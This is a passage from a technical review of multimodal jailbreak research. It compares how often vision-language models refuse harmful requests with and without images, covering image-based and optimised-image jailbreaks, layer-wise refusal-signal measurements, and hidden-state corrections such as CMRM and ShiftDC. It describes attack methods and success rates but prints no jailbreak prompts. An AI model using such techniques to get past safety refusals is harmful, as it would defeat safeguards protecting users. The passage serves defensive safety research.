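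The type of image made little difference to the attack success rate, which averaged 57% with blank images, 57% with noise, 54% with unrelated photographs and 58% with generated images across the ten models. (The paper's text gives an overall average of 50.5%, but its results for the individual models average about 56%.) Qwen-VL-Chat varied most, by about 9 points, with attacks succeeding most often with blank images and least often with unrelated photographs.

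On the plain HADES requests, by contrast, a related photograph raised LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate by 14 points compared with a blank image. A strong text jailbreak may already have suppressed refusal, leaving little for the picture to change. The JailBreakV result therefore does not show that a picture's content is unimportant when the request is plain.

For their text-only comparison, Luo and colleagues ran the language models inside the ten models, rather than the ten models without an image. Text alone often produced a higher rate of harmful answers. Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 92.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 60% to 63% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which contains it. The rate was about the same for OmniLMM-12B with images and its language model, Zephyr-7B, without them.

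This doesn't show that images made LLaVA safer, because training on images had also changed the model, and Luo and colleagues chose the jailbreaks in a way that favoured success on text-only models. They generated 89,940 and kept the 5,000 that had worked on the most language models out of eight, including Vicuna-7B. A jailbreak chosen because it worked on Vicuna will tend to work less well on almost any other model.

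Training seems to matter a great deal. InstructBLIP-7B also contains Vicuna-7B, but its attack success rate was 27% to 32%, about half that of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same texts and kinds of picture.

Luo and colleagues also conclude that text jailbreaks are more effective than image-based ones. They tested FigStep and the three kinds of MM-SafetyBench image on the same ten models and found average success rates between 7% and 19%. But they had selected only the text jailbreaks for success, not the image inputs. The comparison therefore shows that well-chosen text attacks carry over to vision-language models, but not that these models are generally more vulnerable to text.

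### Images optimised against a particular model

The attacks above use ordinary or at least readable pictures. In 2023 and 2024, several groups showed that they could also optimize an image's pixels until a model gave harmful answers. This requires access to the model's weights, so the practical question was whether an image made for an open model would also work on a closed one.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreak images on more than 40 open models. The images always worked on the model they were made to attack, and one image worked for many different requests. The attack took about the same effort whether or not the underlying language model had been through safety training. The same images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language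 model with the attacked model. Images made by attacking eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

Images made to attack one model worked on another only when the two were near copies. When two models had the same starting weights and differed only in some extra training data, an image made for one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. The effect faded as a model's training continued, and little of it was left after two further passes through the data. Strong transfer to a new model required access to many of its close relatives.

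Text attacks had seemed to transfer between models better than image attacks. Earlier researchers had optimised strings of text on open models and found that they also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, though others have questioned that result. Another group reported that image attacks transferred between open models, but Schaeffer and colleagues point to important differences between that work and theirs. They do not claim that transfer is impossible, and the language models in their tests date from 2023 and 2024, so current models could behave differently.

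Optimised images are weak evidence about how refusal normally works. If an image succeeds on one model and fails on a nearly identical one, its effect must depend on fine details of the weights. A blank image is not tuned to a model's weights, but it more than halved the refusal rate of one LLaVA-1.5 version on harmful requests. The cause of that drop is probably more general than whatever makes these optimised images work.

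### What developers report

Developers publish safety results with most major models, but they seldom test the same request both as text alone and with images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI reports no text-only version of these requests, so the test can show whether image safety has improved between models, but not whether it is worse than text safety.

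Scores on this test have also been close to the maximum for some time. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a collection of published results from 2025, lists GPT-4o at 94.6% to 99.5% across six categories of harm and the reasoning version of GPT-5 at 96.8% to 100%. *GPT 5.5*, by the commentator thezvi, describes the image tests for that 2026 model as still saturated. OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 on whether its answers were "not unsafe", which a model can also achieve by misunderstanding the picture.

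Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the text safety measure changed by −3.1% and the image-to-text measure by −2.3% relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These appear to be changes in the rate of violations, which would mean that both kinds of safety improved by similar amounts. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell whether text or image-to-text safety was better. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

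Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias, but no separate section on the safety of image inputs. The multimodal tests it lists measure capabilities such as reading charts.

Outside evaluators have tried to fill the gap. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluated seven frontier models with one protocol for text, image-and-text and image-generation settings, and found very different safety profiles. But a shared protocol doesn't guarantee that the text and image requests were matched, so a model that scored lower with images may have faced harder questions there.

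It is also not always clear whether developers' figures describe the model alone or the whole product. A commercial product surrounds the model with filters, which can block a request before the model receives it or an answer before the user does, so a refusal may not come from the model. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. A request about biology or hacking could fail on one and succeed on the other without any difference in the hidden states.

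According to OpenAI's card for Astra, the safety benchmarks test the model without system-level safeguards. This makes the results more useful for studying refusal but less representative of what users get, which can differ considerably. For example, when GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content, OpenAI added a system-level measure to stop such material from reaching users. The product may therefore be as safe as before even though the model is less safe.

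Filters that check the model's answer are especially relevant to image requests, because the answer is text even when the request is an image. Azulay and colleagues found that a small text classifier caught most of the harmful answers in one of their tests and rarely flagged refusals. Such a filter can make a product safer against harmful image requests without changing which requests the model itself refuses.

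### Where images do worse, no worse or better than text

The measures in this table differ, so the sizes of the gaps are comparable only within a row.

| Effect of the image | Test and model | Text only | With image | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe | HADES requests with unchanged text, LLaVA-1.5 (Li and colleagues) | 26.1% attack success | 68.1% with a related photograph | Old model |
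| Less safe | Harmful requests with a blank picture, one version of LLaVA-1.5 (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) | 61.8% refused | 29.3% refused | Old model; counts refusals, not harmful answers |
| Less safe | MSTS, MiniCPM-2.6 (Röttger and colleagues) | 2.5% unsafe | 7.3% unsafe | The text names the danger more directly |
| Less safe | Encoded requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 (Azulay and colleagues) | 10.7% attack success | 40.9% attack success | Best of five tries; much smaller gaps on other models |
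| Less safe | VLSBench, Qwen2-VL-7B (Hu and colleagues) | 22.5% safe with a description | 16.0% safe | Only 200 items |
| No clear difference | MSTS, GPT-4o (Röttger and colleagues) | 1.0% unsafe | 1.0% unsafe | Very few unsafe replies in either form |
| No clear difference | Text jailbreaks, OmniLMM-12B (Luo and colleagues) | 74.8% attack success on its language model | 73.1% to 76.6% | The text-only test used a different model |
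| Safer | VLSBench, InternVL2.5-8B (Hu and colleagues) | 11.5% safe with a description | 17.0% safe | Only 200 items |
| Safer | Harmful requests with a blank picture, Qwen3-VL-2B (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) | 90.1% refused | 96.8% refused | The model also refused more harmless requests |
| Safer | Optimised attacks tried on other models (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Worked on several closed models | Little or no effect except on near copies | Different studies and models; the text result is disputed |

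## The view that combining image and text delays refusal

One explanation for the cases where an image makes a model less safe is that the refusal signal arises too late. A model's layers run in a fixed order. If it takes many of them to work out what a picture and a sentence mean together, few remain in which to turn that meaning into a refusal. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, made the fullest case for this view. They propose that the model first combines the image $Q_v$ and the text $Q_t$ into one request, and then works out what that request plainly asks for:

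$$(Q_v, Q_t) \to Q^{\text{integrated}} \to Q^{\text{direct}} \to \text{answer}$$

A plain text request is already direct, so the model can skip both steps. A text jailbreak with roundabout wording requires the second step, and a jailbreak with a picture requires both. The refusal signal should therefore appear latest when a jailbreak includes a picture.

The idea fits a finding by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues. When models answered ordinary questions about photographs, the combined image and text information reached the last position in the input only in the higher layers.

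### Measuring refusal at every layer

To test the idea, Jiang and colleagues built a refusal score that can be computed at any layer, using a list of tokens related to refusal. They gave models harmful prompts with images and collected the most frequent words in the refusals. Then, at each layer, they multiplied the hidden state at the last input token by the output matrix $E$, took the five highest-scoring tokens and added any related to refusal to the list. They repeated this until they found few new ones. The final list has 20 tokens, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "dangerous".

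The refusal vector $r$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with 1 for the tokens on the list and 0 for all others. Unlike the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, it lies in vocabulary space. The refusal score of layer $\ell$ is the cosine between $r$ and the vocabulary scores at that layer. If $R$ is the set of listed tokens, this is

$$z_\ell = E\,h_N^{(\ell)}, \qquad F_\ell = \frac{z_\ell \cdot r}{\lVert z_\ell\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert} = \frac{\sum_{w \in R} z_{\ell,w}}{\lVert z_\ell\rVert\sqrt{|R|}}$$

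Suppose the vocabulary had only four words, "sorry", "illegal", "sure" and "bicycle", with scores of 2, 2, 4 and 1 at some layer. The first two are on the list, and their scores add up to 4. The length of $z$ is 5, so $F$ = 4 / (5 × √2) = 0.57. Real values are far smaller because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and only 20 are on the list.

To find the layers that respond to harm, the researchers averaged $F_\ell$ over six unsafe prompts and over six safe ones, and subtracted:

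$$F'_\ell = F_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} - F_\ell^{\text{safe}}$$

They call a layer safety-aware if this difference is above zero. For detection they use a narrower range, which runs from the first to the last layer where the difference is larger than at the final layer. Here is an example for a model with five layers, using values that Jiang and colleagues give in an illustration of the method:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 (final) |
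|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | −0.001 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Safe | −0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Difference | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

All five layers are safety-aware, but only layers 2 and 3 have differences above the final difference of 0.008, so the range is layers 2 to 3. The detector scores a new request by the area under its $F$ curve across that range. A request with values of 0.014 and 0.018 in those layers scores (0.014 + 0.018) / 2 = 0.016, while the safe row scores 0.0065. With a threshold of 0.010, the detector would flag the new request and pass the safe one. In the 32-layer LLaVA-1.6-7B, the rule selected layers 16 to 29.

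### Later peaks with jailbreaks and generated images

Jiang and colleagues then plotted $F_\ell$ across the layers for four kinds of harmful request.

| Wording | Text only | With a generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Strong signal | Strong signal |
| Jailbreak | Weaker signal, later peak | Weaker signal, latest peak |

They also report that the layer where the signal peaks correlates strongly with the attack success rate. When the peak came later, the model was more likely to give a harmful answer.

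Their detection results show that the score can distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones before the model writes anything. On LLaVA, it separated MM-SafetyBench requests from safe inputs with an AUROC of 0.997, and requests in FigStep's typographic images with 0.846. The best of the seven other methods they tested reached 0.889 and 0.760. In a separate test, using only the unselected layers reduced the AUROC on FigStep images from 0.830 to 0.502, about chance.

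These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. In the image tests, the safe examples all came from MM-Vet, a general benchmark of skills such as recognising objects and reading text. They differed from the unsafe examples in format as well as harmfulness, so the score may partly reflect the difference in format.

When Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector of their own in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, they also reran this one. On LLaVA, it again did very well on HADES, with an AUROC of 0.989, but it scored 0.327 on another attack. That is far enough below 0.5 to mean that the attacks usually had lower refusal scores than the safe inputs. Its average AUROC across six attacks was 0.823 on LLaVA, 0.829 on CogVLM and 0.775 on Qwen2.5-VL. The signal is therefore present for many image attacks and missing or reversed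 for some. They tested how well the score detects attacks and did not repeat the comparison of peak layers.

### Why a late signal would matter

A model can still refuse when its refusal signal peaks late. It computes its first word from the hidden state at the final layer, so a signal that peaks at layer 28 is closer to the output than one that peaks at layer 22. The delay would matter only if an earlier computation depended on the signal being present by a certain layer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that combining image and text weakens early safety detection, but they don't identify a computation that depends on the signal in this way.

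In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that matter most for refusal. They switched off one head at a time on 100 harmful MM-SafetyBench requests that the model had refused, and measured how much this changed the final-layer hidden states. They excluded heads that mattered as much for harmless questions. The remaining heads were mostly in the earlier layers. Switching off the top five raised the attack success rate on previously refused requests by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 points in MiniGPT-v2-7B. In MiniGPT-v2, however, harmful and harmless inputs did not form separate groups until around layer 15. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model may judge safety before it fully understands the input.

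The head-removal experiment is causal evidence that those heads support refusal, but it may overstate their role. The researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense from a model damaged by the removal would also count.

Their proposed remedy gives some evidence on timing. They replaced the hidden states at one layer with their projections onto the states from a layer that better captures meaning, then trained a classifier on the model's output scores to decide whether to refuse. If the problem is that early safety layers lack information from later ones, carrying that information backwards should help most. In Qwen-VL-7B, the direction made almost no difference. Projecting layer 5's states onto layer 7's, which carries information backwards, gave an overall accuracy of 95.8%, and projecting layer 9's onto layer 7's, which carries it forwards, gave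 95.7%. This is weak evidence either way, because the refusal decisions came from a trained classifier rather than from the model itself.

Research on factual recall offers a clearer example of a model identifying an image too late. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models information that contradicted what they had learnt in training. For example, a prompt might falsely state that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then ask where the tower is. Models tended to follow the prompt when the text named the subject, and to answer from memory when a picture showed it. Paraselli and colleagues attribute this to the extra layers a model needs to identify a pictured subject, which leave it too late to suppress the usual recall. Step-by-step reasoning did not seem to close the gap.

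Refusal could work the same way, with a tendency to comply that the model must suppress by a certain layer. But a model has to identify a landmark before it can recall a fact about it, whereas it can often refuse a request based on the text alone. The two cases are most similar when the text is neutral and only the image shows what the request is about.

### When harm becomes visible in the layers

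Other measurements of timing partly support the delay view. In *Innocence in the Crossfire*, Nandi, Joshi and Chakraborty (2025) found that harmful text had separated from harmless text by about layers 3 to 7, and harmful images from harmless images by about layers 15 to 22. The separation broke down when an input contained both text and an image.

The delay view predicts this pattern, but the text and the images did not express the same requests. The harmful texts were questions, while the harmful images were pictures of things such as drugs, firearms and violence. A model might recognise a harmful question early and a disturbing picture late even if images did not delay the processing of a request. The breakdown with combined inputs is also hard to interpret, because the text was harmful in both groups or harmless in both, and only the pictures differed. When the text was harmful, both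 groups consisted of harmful requests, so there was no obvious reason for a model to separate them.

Liang and colleagues found almost the opposite. They trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish harmful text with a matching generated image from harmless text with a matching image. The probes were more than 90% accurate by layer 4, whereas probes on text-only models typically reach that accuracy around layer 10. Liang and colleagues suggest that the image helps the model recognise harm sooner. However, their harmful texts were instructions from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and their harmless ones came from GQA, a set of questions about photographs, so a probe could distinguish them early by style or subject.

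The most informative comparison keeps the harmful words the same and varies how easy they are to read. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, found that probes trained on text detected harm in the shallow layers when pictures of text were clear, but only in deeper layers when the pictures were degraded. A delay can occur, at least as measured by these probes, and it seems to come from deciphering the input, since clear pictures showed no such delay.

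This evidence suggests that an image might delay refusal if the model has to work out its meaning, but need not if it is easy to read. In some models, the signal may never appear. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, harmful images produced no distinct response in the layers that respond distinctly to harmful text, according to *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025).

### Indirect wording as the cause

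The strongest evidence against a general delay comes from Jiang and colleagues' own comparison. When the text stated the request directly, the refusal signal stayed strong even with a matching generated image added. If combining image and text always delayed refusal, it should have been delayed here too, because the model still had to process the image.

The large difference was between direct and jailbreak wording, even without an image. Generated images moved the peak later only for jailbreaks. Even there, the image may have made the request more indirect by carrying part of its meaning, as in the implicitly harmful inputs of MM-SafetyBench. The model would then have had more to infer, and text that was equally hard to interpret might have produced the same late peak.

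*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* tests the effect of wording alone in two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Each pair of inputs had the same unsafe image and the same underlying intent, but one text was explicitly harmful and the other sounded harmless. The researchers compared the inputs on Jiang and colleagues' refusal axis and on a second axis for general meaning. At a middle layer, the two versions were close in meaning, but the explicit one was much nearer to refusal. Because both versions had the same image, its presence can't explain the difference. The researchers measured only one layer, so the result shows that wording changes the strength of the refusal signal, but not whether it changes the signal's timing.

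A fair test of whether combining image and text delays refusal would compare direct and indirect requests, each with and without an image, and would match the indirect versions for how much the model must infer. Jiang and colleagues' four conditions come close to this design but don't match the indirect requests this way.

### A later peak or a weaker signal

The position of a peak is a poor measure of when something starts. If an image weakens the refusal signal mainly in the middle layers, the highest remaining value can come later even though nothing has been delayed. The following invented values, in thousandths, show the difference:

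| Refusal score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text request | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Same signal, one layer later | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Signal weakened in the middle | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Both altered signals peak at layer 4 instead of layer 3. The delayed signal peaks as high as the original and is slightly stronger than it at the final layer. Only the weakened signal, which is lower than the original at the final layer, gives an obvious reason for the model to comply.

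Jiang and colleagues' results look more like a weakened refusal signal than a delayed one, or at least a mixture of the two. They report that jailbreaks reduce the signal's total strength as well as moving its peak. The gap between unsafe and safe prompts also tends to shrink towards the end of the model, and in LLaVA-1.6-7B's final layer many harmful FigStep requests scored lower on refusal than harmless inputs. If the signal were only delayed, it should still have been strong there. Across the layers, Liang and colleagues' probes likewise gave attacked inputs a lower average probability of being unsafe than plain harmful inputs, though a higher one than safe inputs.

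*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026), which Lee and colleagues cite as the work of Wang and colleagues, reports that the refusal vector collapses, or becomes much shorter, in the middle layers of omni-modal models, which handle further types of input such as audio. The study used a dataset called AdvBench-Omni, which separates what a request means from the form in which it arrives. If the vector is a difference in means, like that of Arditi and colleagues, a shorter one means that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless inputs less sharply along that direction. For example, if the vector shrinks from (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), its direction stays the same but its length falls from 5 to 1. Such a collapse could produce the late peaks in HiddenDetect even if refusal is not delayed.

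Wang and colleagues also found a refusal direction shared by all types of input, and trained small add-on modules to steer the model along it with varying strength. This raised refusals of harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2%. Since strengthening the signal helped, the result supports the idea that a weak signal is part of the problem. It doesn't rule out a delay, because strong enough steering could also make up for a signal that arrives late.

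The difference Azulay and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-32B was also one of strength, with harmful text activating the refusal direction most strongly in the late layers and harmful images activating it only moderately.

Jiang and colleagues report that late peaks correlate with successful attacks, but they base this on plotted curves for the four kinds of request and give no correlation coefficient. Even if the correlation holds, late peaks may not cause the harmful answers, because a request that is hard to understand could cause both.

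### What the refusal words measure

HiddenDetect's score depends on which words are on the list. About half of the 20 tokens describe harm or danger, such as "criminal", "deadly" and "harmful", and only about a third typically open a refusal, such as "sorry". The words "cannot" and "unable", which Jiang and colleagues give as examples of refusal words, are not on the final list. A high score could therefore mean that the model is close to naming the danger or close to refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that in text models one can happen without the other, so a late peak in the score doesn't necessarily mean that the model decides to refuse late.

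Because the score relies on the output matrix, a low value in an early or middle layer also does not necessarily mean that the signal is absent there. Images could make low values more misleading if the model represents their meaning differently from that of text until its late layers.

The score is a cosine, so it falls when the scores of unrelated words such as "bicycle" grow. Images could therefore also lower it just by adding other content. Measuring how far the refusal words outscore words such as "sure" would avoid this problem.

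Good detection does not resolve these doubts, since the directions that Lee and colleagues found could detect harm without controlling refusal.

### The search for a causal test

In their one intervention inside a model, Jiang and colleagues increased the weights of the selected layers in LLaVA-1.6-7B and counted refusals of harmless requests that contained malicious-sounding words, each paired with a harmless image. The model originally refused 33 requests. Scaling the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1 raised the number to 47, and scaling by 1.2 raised it to 49. Scaling only half of these layers had a smaller effect.

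This result suggests that these layers influence refusal, although the researchers report no comparison with layers outside the range. The experiment does not test the delay, because they did not make the signal arrive earlier or later. The requests were also harmless, so the extra refusals were over-refusals.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares interventions at different depths. In LLaVA-OneVision, the average attack success rate was 21.7% with a defence applied to the middle layers, compared with 26.8% for the early layers and 23.8% for the late ones. In Qwen2.5-VL, the corresponding rates were 11.5%, 12.1% and 13.8%. The defence worked best in the middle layers of both models, but in Qwen2.5-VL the difference from the early layers was less than one percentage point. These results show where a defence works best, which may not be where the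 refusal signal first appears.

Activation patching could test the delay directly. Researchers could take the refusal component of the hidden state at the last input token of a text request the model refuses, and copy it into the same layer of an equivalent image request the model answers. If the delay view is right, adding the component at an early layer should restore refusal, but adding the same amount after the supposed deadline should not. If the signal is only too weak, adding it late should also work.

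In the closest existing test, Song, Han and colleagues asked models to transcribe the text in a picture, assess whether it was harmful and only then respond. This greatly reduced harmful answers. The result fits the delay view, because the models no longer had to decipher the picture and decide whether to refuse at the same point. But the instruction also told them to check for harm, and that alone could have made them more careful. Asking only for a transcription before the answer would separate the two effects.

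The delay view has difficulty explaining the effects of blank images. A blank image contains nothing to decipher, yet it made one version of LLaVA-1.5 refuse less often and Qwen3-VL-2B refuse more often. A delay should only make refusal less likely. In three of the five models that Zhang, Feng and colleagues examined, the blank image had already shifted the refusal signal at the last input token in the same direction as the model's refusal rate. Delay may still contribute when a model has to work out a request from an image, but blank images must affect refusal in some other way.

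## The view that an image moves the hidden state away from where refusal was learnt

A different explanation can account for blank images, because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. In an adapted model, the language model learnt to refuse before it had processed any pictures, so it learnt from the hidden states that text produces. An image changes those states, and if it moves them far enough or in the wrong direction, the model may stop refusing even though the layers responsible for refusal still work for text.

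The image-induced shift is the hidden state with the image minus the hidden state for the same text without it. For text $t$, image $v$ and layer $\ell$,

$$\Delta h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)}(t, v) - h^{(\ell)}(t)$$

Researchers usually measure the shift in the hidden state at the last input token. Any image that affects the model causes some shift, so a shift alone is not evidence of a safety problem. Researchers also need to show that the shift lowers refusal, and preferably which part of it does.

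### When a picture and its caption produce different states

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 pictures of things such as guns, knives, alcohol and pornography, and had a vision-language model write a caption for each. They gave three models either the picture or the caption, asked for a description of the harmful content, and counted how often each declined. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B declined for 51.9% of the gun captions and 2.0% of the gun pictures. For knives, Qwen-VL-Chat declined for 88.7% of the captions and 5.4% of the pictures.

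The language models inside these systems refused the captions about as often as the full models did, so training on images had not erased refusal of harmful text. But that refusal had not extended to pictures. The test probably overstates the danger, because describing a photo of a beer or a cigarette is not much of a safety failure.

To find where refusal of text begins, Xu and colleagues multiplied the last token's hidden state at each layer $j$ by the output matrix and measured how much the probability of each word $w$ had grown since the layer before:

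$$D_j(w) = \log \frac{P_j(w)}{P_{j-1}(w)}$$

The researchers took refusal to begin at the first layer where the score for a word such as "sorry" rose more than the score for any other word. They then blocked attention to the harmful words in the caption, five layers at a time, and refusals fell most when they blocked it at the layers this method had picked out.

At the refusal layers, the average hidden state of the image tokens had a low cosine similarity to that of the caption, well below the similarity that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave the same pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that these layers receive pictures in a form they can't interpret. But cosines from two different networks are not on a common scale, so this comparison is weak evidence.

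Their intervention is more informative. They added the caption's average state to the state of every image token $k$:

$$\tilde h_k^{(j)} = h_k^{(j)} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i^{(j)}$$

where $c_i$ are the states of the caption's $m$ tokens. The models then declined far more of the harmful pictures, especially when the researchers did this at the refusal layers. This shows that the layers respond to harm in the form that text gives it. It doesn't show that the picture's own states contained the same information in a different form, because the caption supplied that information too.

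Xu and colleagues also trained a model to bring each picture's average hidden state closer to its caption's, rewarding a high cosine between the two at every layer. Without any safety training on images, the model refused 30.8% of the gun pictures and 29.4% of the knife pictures, compared with 2.0% and 1.2% for LLaVA-1.6, which is built on the same language model. It did about as well as comparable models on ordinary image tasks. It also received a related text for each picture, but even without that text it did better than LLaVA-1.5. Closer alignment between pictures and text seems to carry some refusal over to pictures, though the rates stayed well below those for captions.

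### Subtracting the effect of a meaningless picture

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the harmful content was in the picture. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested requests whose text was harmful and whose pictures were harmless and unnecessary. On 1,110 such requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 61.5% of the time with the picture and 1.9% without it. Replacing the picture with a caption lowered the rate to 5.5%, so the information in the picture can't explain most of the rise. The gap was smaller on 330 text jailbreaks, at 21.5% with a picture and 12.7% without.

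The researchers plotted the final-layer states of the last input token in two dimensions. Inputs with any picture, including a blank one, lay apart from inputs with text alone. They therefore model the state with a picture as an ideal state $h^*$ plus an unwanted offset, which they estimate using a meaningless picture $v_0$:

$$h(t, v) = h^*(t, v) + \alpha\,[h(t, v_0) - h(t)]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much of the offset is present. Solving for the ideal state gives the correction, which they call CMRM:

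$$h^*(t, v) = h(t, v) + \alpha\,[h(t) - h(t, v_0)]$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the result is the text-only state plus whatever the real image adds beyond what a meaningless image would add. CMRM makes this change to the last token's hidden state in every layer. One version computes the offset separately for each request, and another, which takes less compute, uses a single direction estimated from a set of examples. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on the 1,110 requests.

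| Model | With picture | Text only | CMRM, single direction | CMRM, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53% | 1.91% | 5.41% | 3.15% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80% | 0.68% | 4.95% | 0.79% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09% | 4.13% | 1.91% | 1.46% |

Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points at most. A direction estimated from the plain requests also lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on the text jailbreaks, from 21.5% to 6.1%. Larger values of $\alpha$ sometimes reduced unsafe answers further but made the model less useful, and at $\alpha = 2.0$ it began to malfunction.

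Part of this success follows from the arithmetic. If the request comes with the meaningless picture, then $h(t, v) = h(t, v_0)$, and the per-request correction with $\alpha = 1$ restores $h(t)$. The model should then refuse much as it does for text, whatever had caused it not to refuse. The results with real photographs are a better test, but those photographs had little to do with the requests, so their effect may have been close to that of a blank picture.

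CMRM therefore shows that changing the hidden states at the last input token is enough to restore refusal, but it does not show which part of the shift had reduced refusal. Liu, Shang and colleagues also do not report a control that changed the states by the same amount in a random direction.

### Removing only the part that looks safe

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the harmful part of the shift from the part that carries ordinary information about the picture. Their unsafe inputs were neutrally worded questions from MM-SafetyBench, each paired with a picture that contained the harmful content. For the text version, they kept the question and replaced the picture with a caption. Their safe inputs came from LLaVA's training data.

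In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, linear probes trained on the text versions to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones were about 90% accurate on new text inputs but only about 60% accurate on inputs with images. The probes classified about 95% of the safe image inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. If images had only added noise to the hidden states, the probes should have misclassified many more safe inputs.

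Even their probes trained on image inputs reached only about 65% accuracy, which is harder to explain by a shift alone. If an image moved every state by the same amount, safe and unsafe inputs would stay as far apart as before, and retraining should have restored the accuracy. The two groups must therefore have become harder to separate as well, possibly because the text was neutral and the models did not always work out what the pictures implied.

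Zou and colleagues then computed a safety direction from the text versions, as the average state for safe inputs minus the average for unsafe ones:

$$s = \mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{unsafe}}$$

This direction points roughly opposite to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Its cosine with the average shift from caption to image was above 0.7 for unsafe inputs that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. A blank image beside harmful text also moved the state towards the safe side.

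Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along $s$. If $x_v$ is the state with the image, $x_c$ the state with the caption and $m = x_v - x_c$ the difference, the corrected state is

$$\hat x = x_v - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

Multiplying both sides by $s$ shows what this does:

$$\hat x \cdot s = x_v \cdot s - m \cdot s = x_c \cdot s$$

After correction, the image request has exactly the same position along the safety direction as its caption version, and it keeps all the other information from the picture. A harmless request with a harmless caption should therefore still be represented as safe.

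ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on FigStep from 62.4% to 8.5%. On MM-SafetyBench with typographic images, the average rate fell from 69.3% to 39.7%. It stayed that high mainly because the average includes the categories on law, finance, health and government decisions, where attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time with or without ShiftDC. On illegal activity alone, the rate fell from 70.3% to 6.4%. Zou and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

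Much of the gain may come from the caption, which describes the picture's harmful content in words. Replacing the picture with its caption gave almost the same safety as ShiftDC, with attack success rates of 9.7% on FigStep and 43.0% on typographic MM-SafetyBench. But it lowered the score on the general benchmark MM-Vet from 30.5 to 25.4, while ShiftDC kept it at 30.4. ShiftDC's main advantage over captions is that the model can still use the picture.

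Wei and colleagues' objection to reworded requests applies here. They measure a different component of the shift, the one that separates harmful requests the model answers from those it refuses. Their objection applies only partly to the blank-image result, because the text in that test still stated the harm.

### A shift removed in two dimensions

To see how the two corrections differ, suppose each hidden state consisted of only two numbers. The first measures how far the state points towards refusal, and the second measures everything else. The model refuses when the first number is above 3.

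| Input | Hidden state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | (5, 1) | Refusal |
| Same text with a blank picture | (2, 5) | Compliance |
| Same text with a photograph | (1, 7) | Compliance |
| Photograph, corrected by CMRM | (4, 3) | Refusal |
| Photograph, corrected by ShiftDC | (5, 7) | Refusal |

The photograph's image-induced shift is (1, 7) − (5, 1) = (−4, 6). CMRM adds the text state minus the blank-picture state, (5, 1) − (2, 5) = (3, −4), to the photograph's state, giving (4, 3). For ShiftDC, let the safety direction be (−1, 0) and let the plain text replace the caption version. The shift's component along that direction is (−4, 0), and subtracting it from (1, 7) gives (5, 7).

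Both corrections bring back refusal. CMRM also removes more than half of the second number, which could include information the model needs to describe the photograph. ShiftDC doesn't change that number, but it depends on having found the right safety direction.

### An audit with a random direction as control

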